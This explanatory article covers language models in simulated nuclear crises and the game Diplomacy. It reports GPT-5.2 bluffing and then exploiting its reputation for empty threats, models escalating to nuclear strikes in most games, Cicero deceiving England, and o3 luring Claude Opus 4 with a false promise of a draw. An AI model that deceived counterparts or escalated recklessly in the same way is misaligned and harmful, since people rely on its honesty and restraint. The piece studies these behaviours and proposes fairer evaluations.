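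This kind of reputation mattered in one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did, and in turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini predicted another conventional attack in turn 19, but GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of several nuclear strikes and chose that option. An accident then turned the campaign into all-out war. GPT-5.2's last announcement was truthful, although Payne describes it as exploiting its reputation for empty threats. Its earlier bluffs had made the truth hard to believe, much as German leaders dismissed Russia's warning in 1914.

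### How far the models escalated

At least one country reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95 percent of the games. This figure may overstate actual use, because two of the actions that score higher than a limited strike are only threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

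Rivals backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions and 27 percent of explicit conditional threats.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. Without a stated deadline, it lost all four matches against the other models and reached the nuclear-strike level in 17 percent of its games. With a deadline, it won six of eight and always reached that level. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, including an enemy about to launch a first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, so the time limit may not have been the only cause.

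Honesty did not reliably lead to restraint. When Claude played itself, both sides rated each other as highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by turn 4 and one had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible but played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. A threat to attack and a promise to hold back can both be honest and believable, but a rival should respond to them very differently.

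### Cicero and the board game Diplomacy

Researchers have also studied negotiation between states through Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players lead the European powers before the First World War. The players talk privately, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Nobody can do well for long without allies, but no promise is binding.

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combined a language model with a program that planned moves. In 40 online games of Diplomacy against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once. Meta's researchers tried to make it honest by basing its messages on its planned moves. They called it largely honest and helpful, and one of them said that it never intentionally backstabbed an ally but sometimes changed its mind.

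In 2024 Peter Park and colleagues disputed this, using Meta's own game records. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend that sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. A change of mind would not explain this, because Cicero had made the plan before the promise.

The records also show a weakness in Meta's method. An agent can make a promise sincerely, then recalculate a turn later and break it for a better move. An ally who has left a border undefended then loses as much as if the promise had been a lie. A developer would therefore have to give the agent a reason to keep its word, as well as check that its messages match its current plans.

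Cicero seems to have succeeded mainly through better tactics rather than deception. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues reported this in 2024 after running two dozen further games between Cicero and people, in which it was worse than people at both deceiving and persuading.

General-purpose language models can now play the game without special training. In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every had such models play each other. OpenAI's o3 won most often, which Duffy attributed largely to deception. In one game o3 drew Claude Opus 4 away from an ally by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, then eliminated Claude and won. This supports the premise that misstating information can bring an advantage, at least against a trusting counterpart in a game that will soon end. But the evidence comes from a few games and striking episodes, so it can't reliably show how often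 models deceive.

### What a fairer test would need

One objection to these results is that the games reward ruthlessness. Diplomacy players expect lies, and a player who never breaks an alliance will rarely win outright. Payne's simulation left even less room for cooperation, because one side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so a country that made a concession immediately lost ground. Nuclear strikes weakened both armies, but destroyed cities did not count in the result, and every match between different models had a winner. In Fearon's terms, the scoring left out most of the costs of war, which removed the range of bargains that both sides would prefer to fighting.

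The briefings also encouraged this behaviour. They told leaders that backing down would cost them their allies, that whoever held more land would take the whole prize, or that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. One leader's profile called him cunning and unpredictable. The models acted as the story suggested, and that profile may be much of the reason Gemini claimed to be using its unpredictability as a deliberate tool.

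Payne replies that the three models had the same briefings and behaved very differently, so the briefings cannot explain everything. That is a good reason to take the differences between models seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the high level of escalation all three shared came from the models rather than the briefings. Developers have since replaced all three models, and 21 games are too few to estimate how often rare events occur.

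A fairer test could start from the dispute between North and South. Each agent would know its own country's strength but not its rival's, and war would lower both scores. Before acting, agents could exchange messages, propose any division of the prize, and offer inspections that revealed both their strength and their weak points. With the figures above, an agent that reasoned like Fearon's leaders would cause a war in 30 percent of games. If there were fewer wars, the agents would have found some way to believe each other, and researchers could check every message against the true strengths to see whether honesty was the reason.

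The researchers could then change one condition at a time: whether the same countries would meet again, whether striking first brought an advantage, whether a third party could enforce a bargain, and whether the leaders' profiles were bold or neutral. They would also need people to play the same games, because otherwise they would find it hard to tell whether escalation comes from the model or the scenario. Payne cites an experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which older models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

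Finally, the agents should come from different developers, as a real crisis would probably pit one state's models against another's. SIPRI observes that no framework requires or enables AI companies to test their agents against each other's, and proposes neutral environments for such tests. Governments would have reason to keep their own military agents out of these environments, since a rival that watched an agent in many simulated crises would learn how to beat it in a real one.
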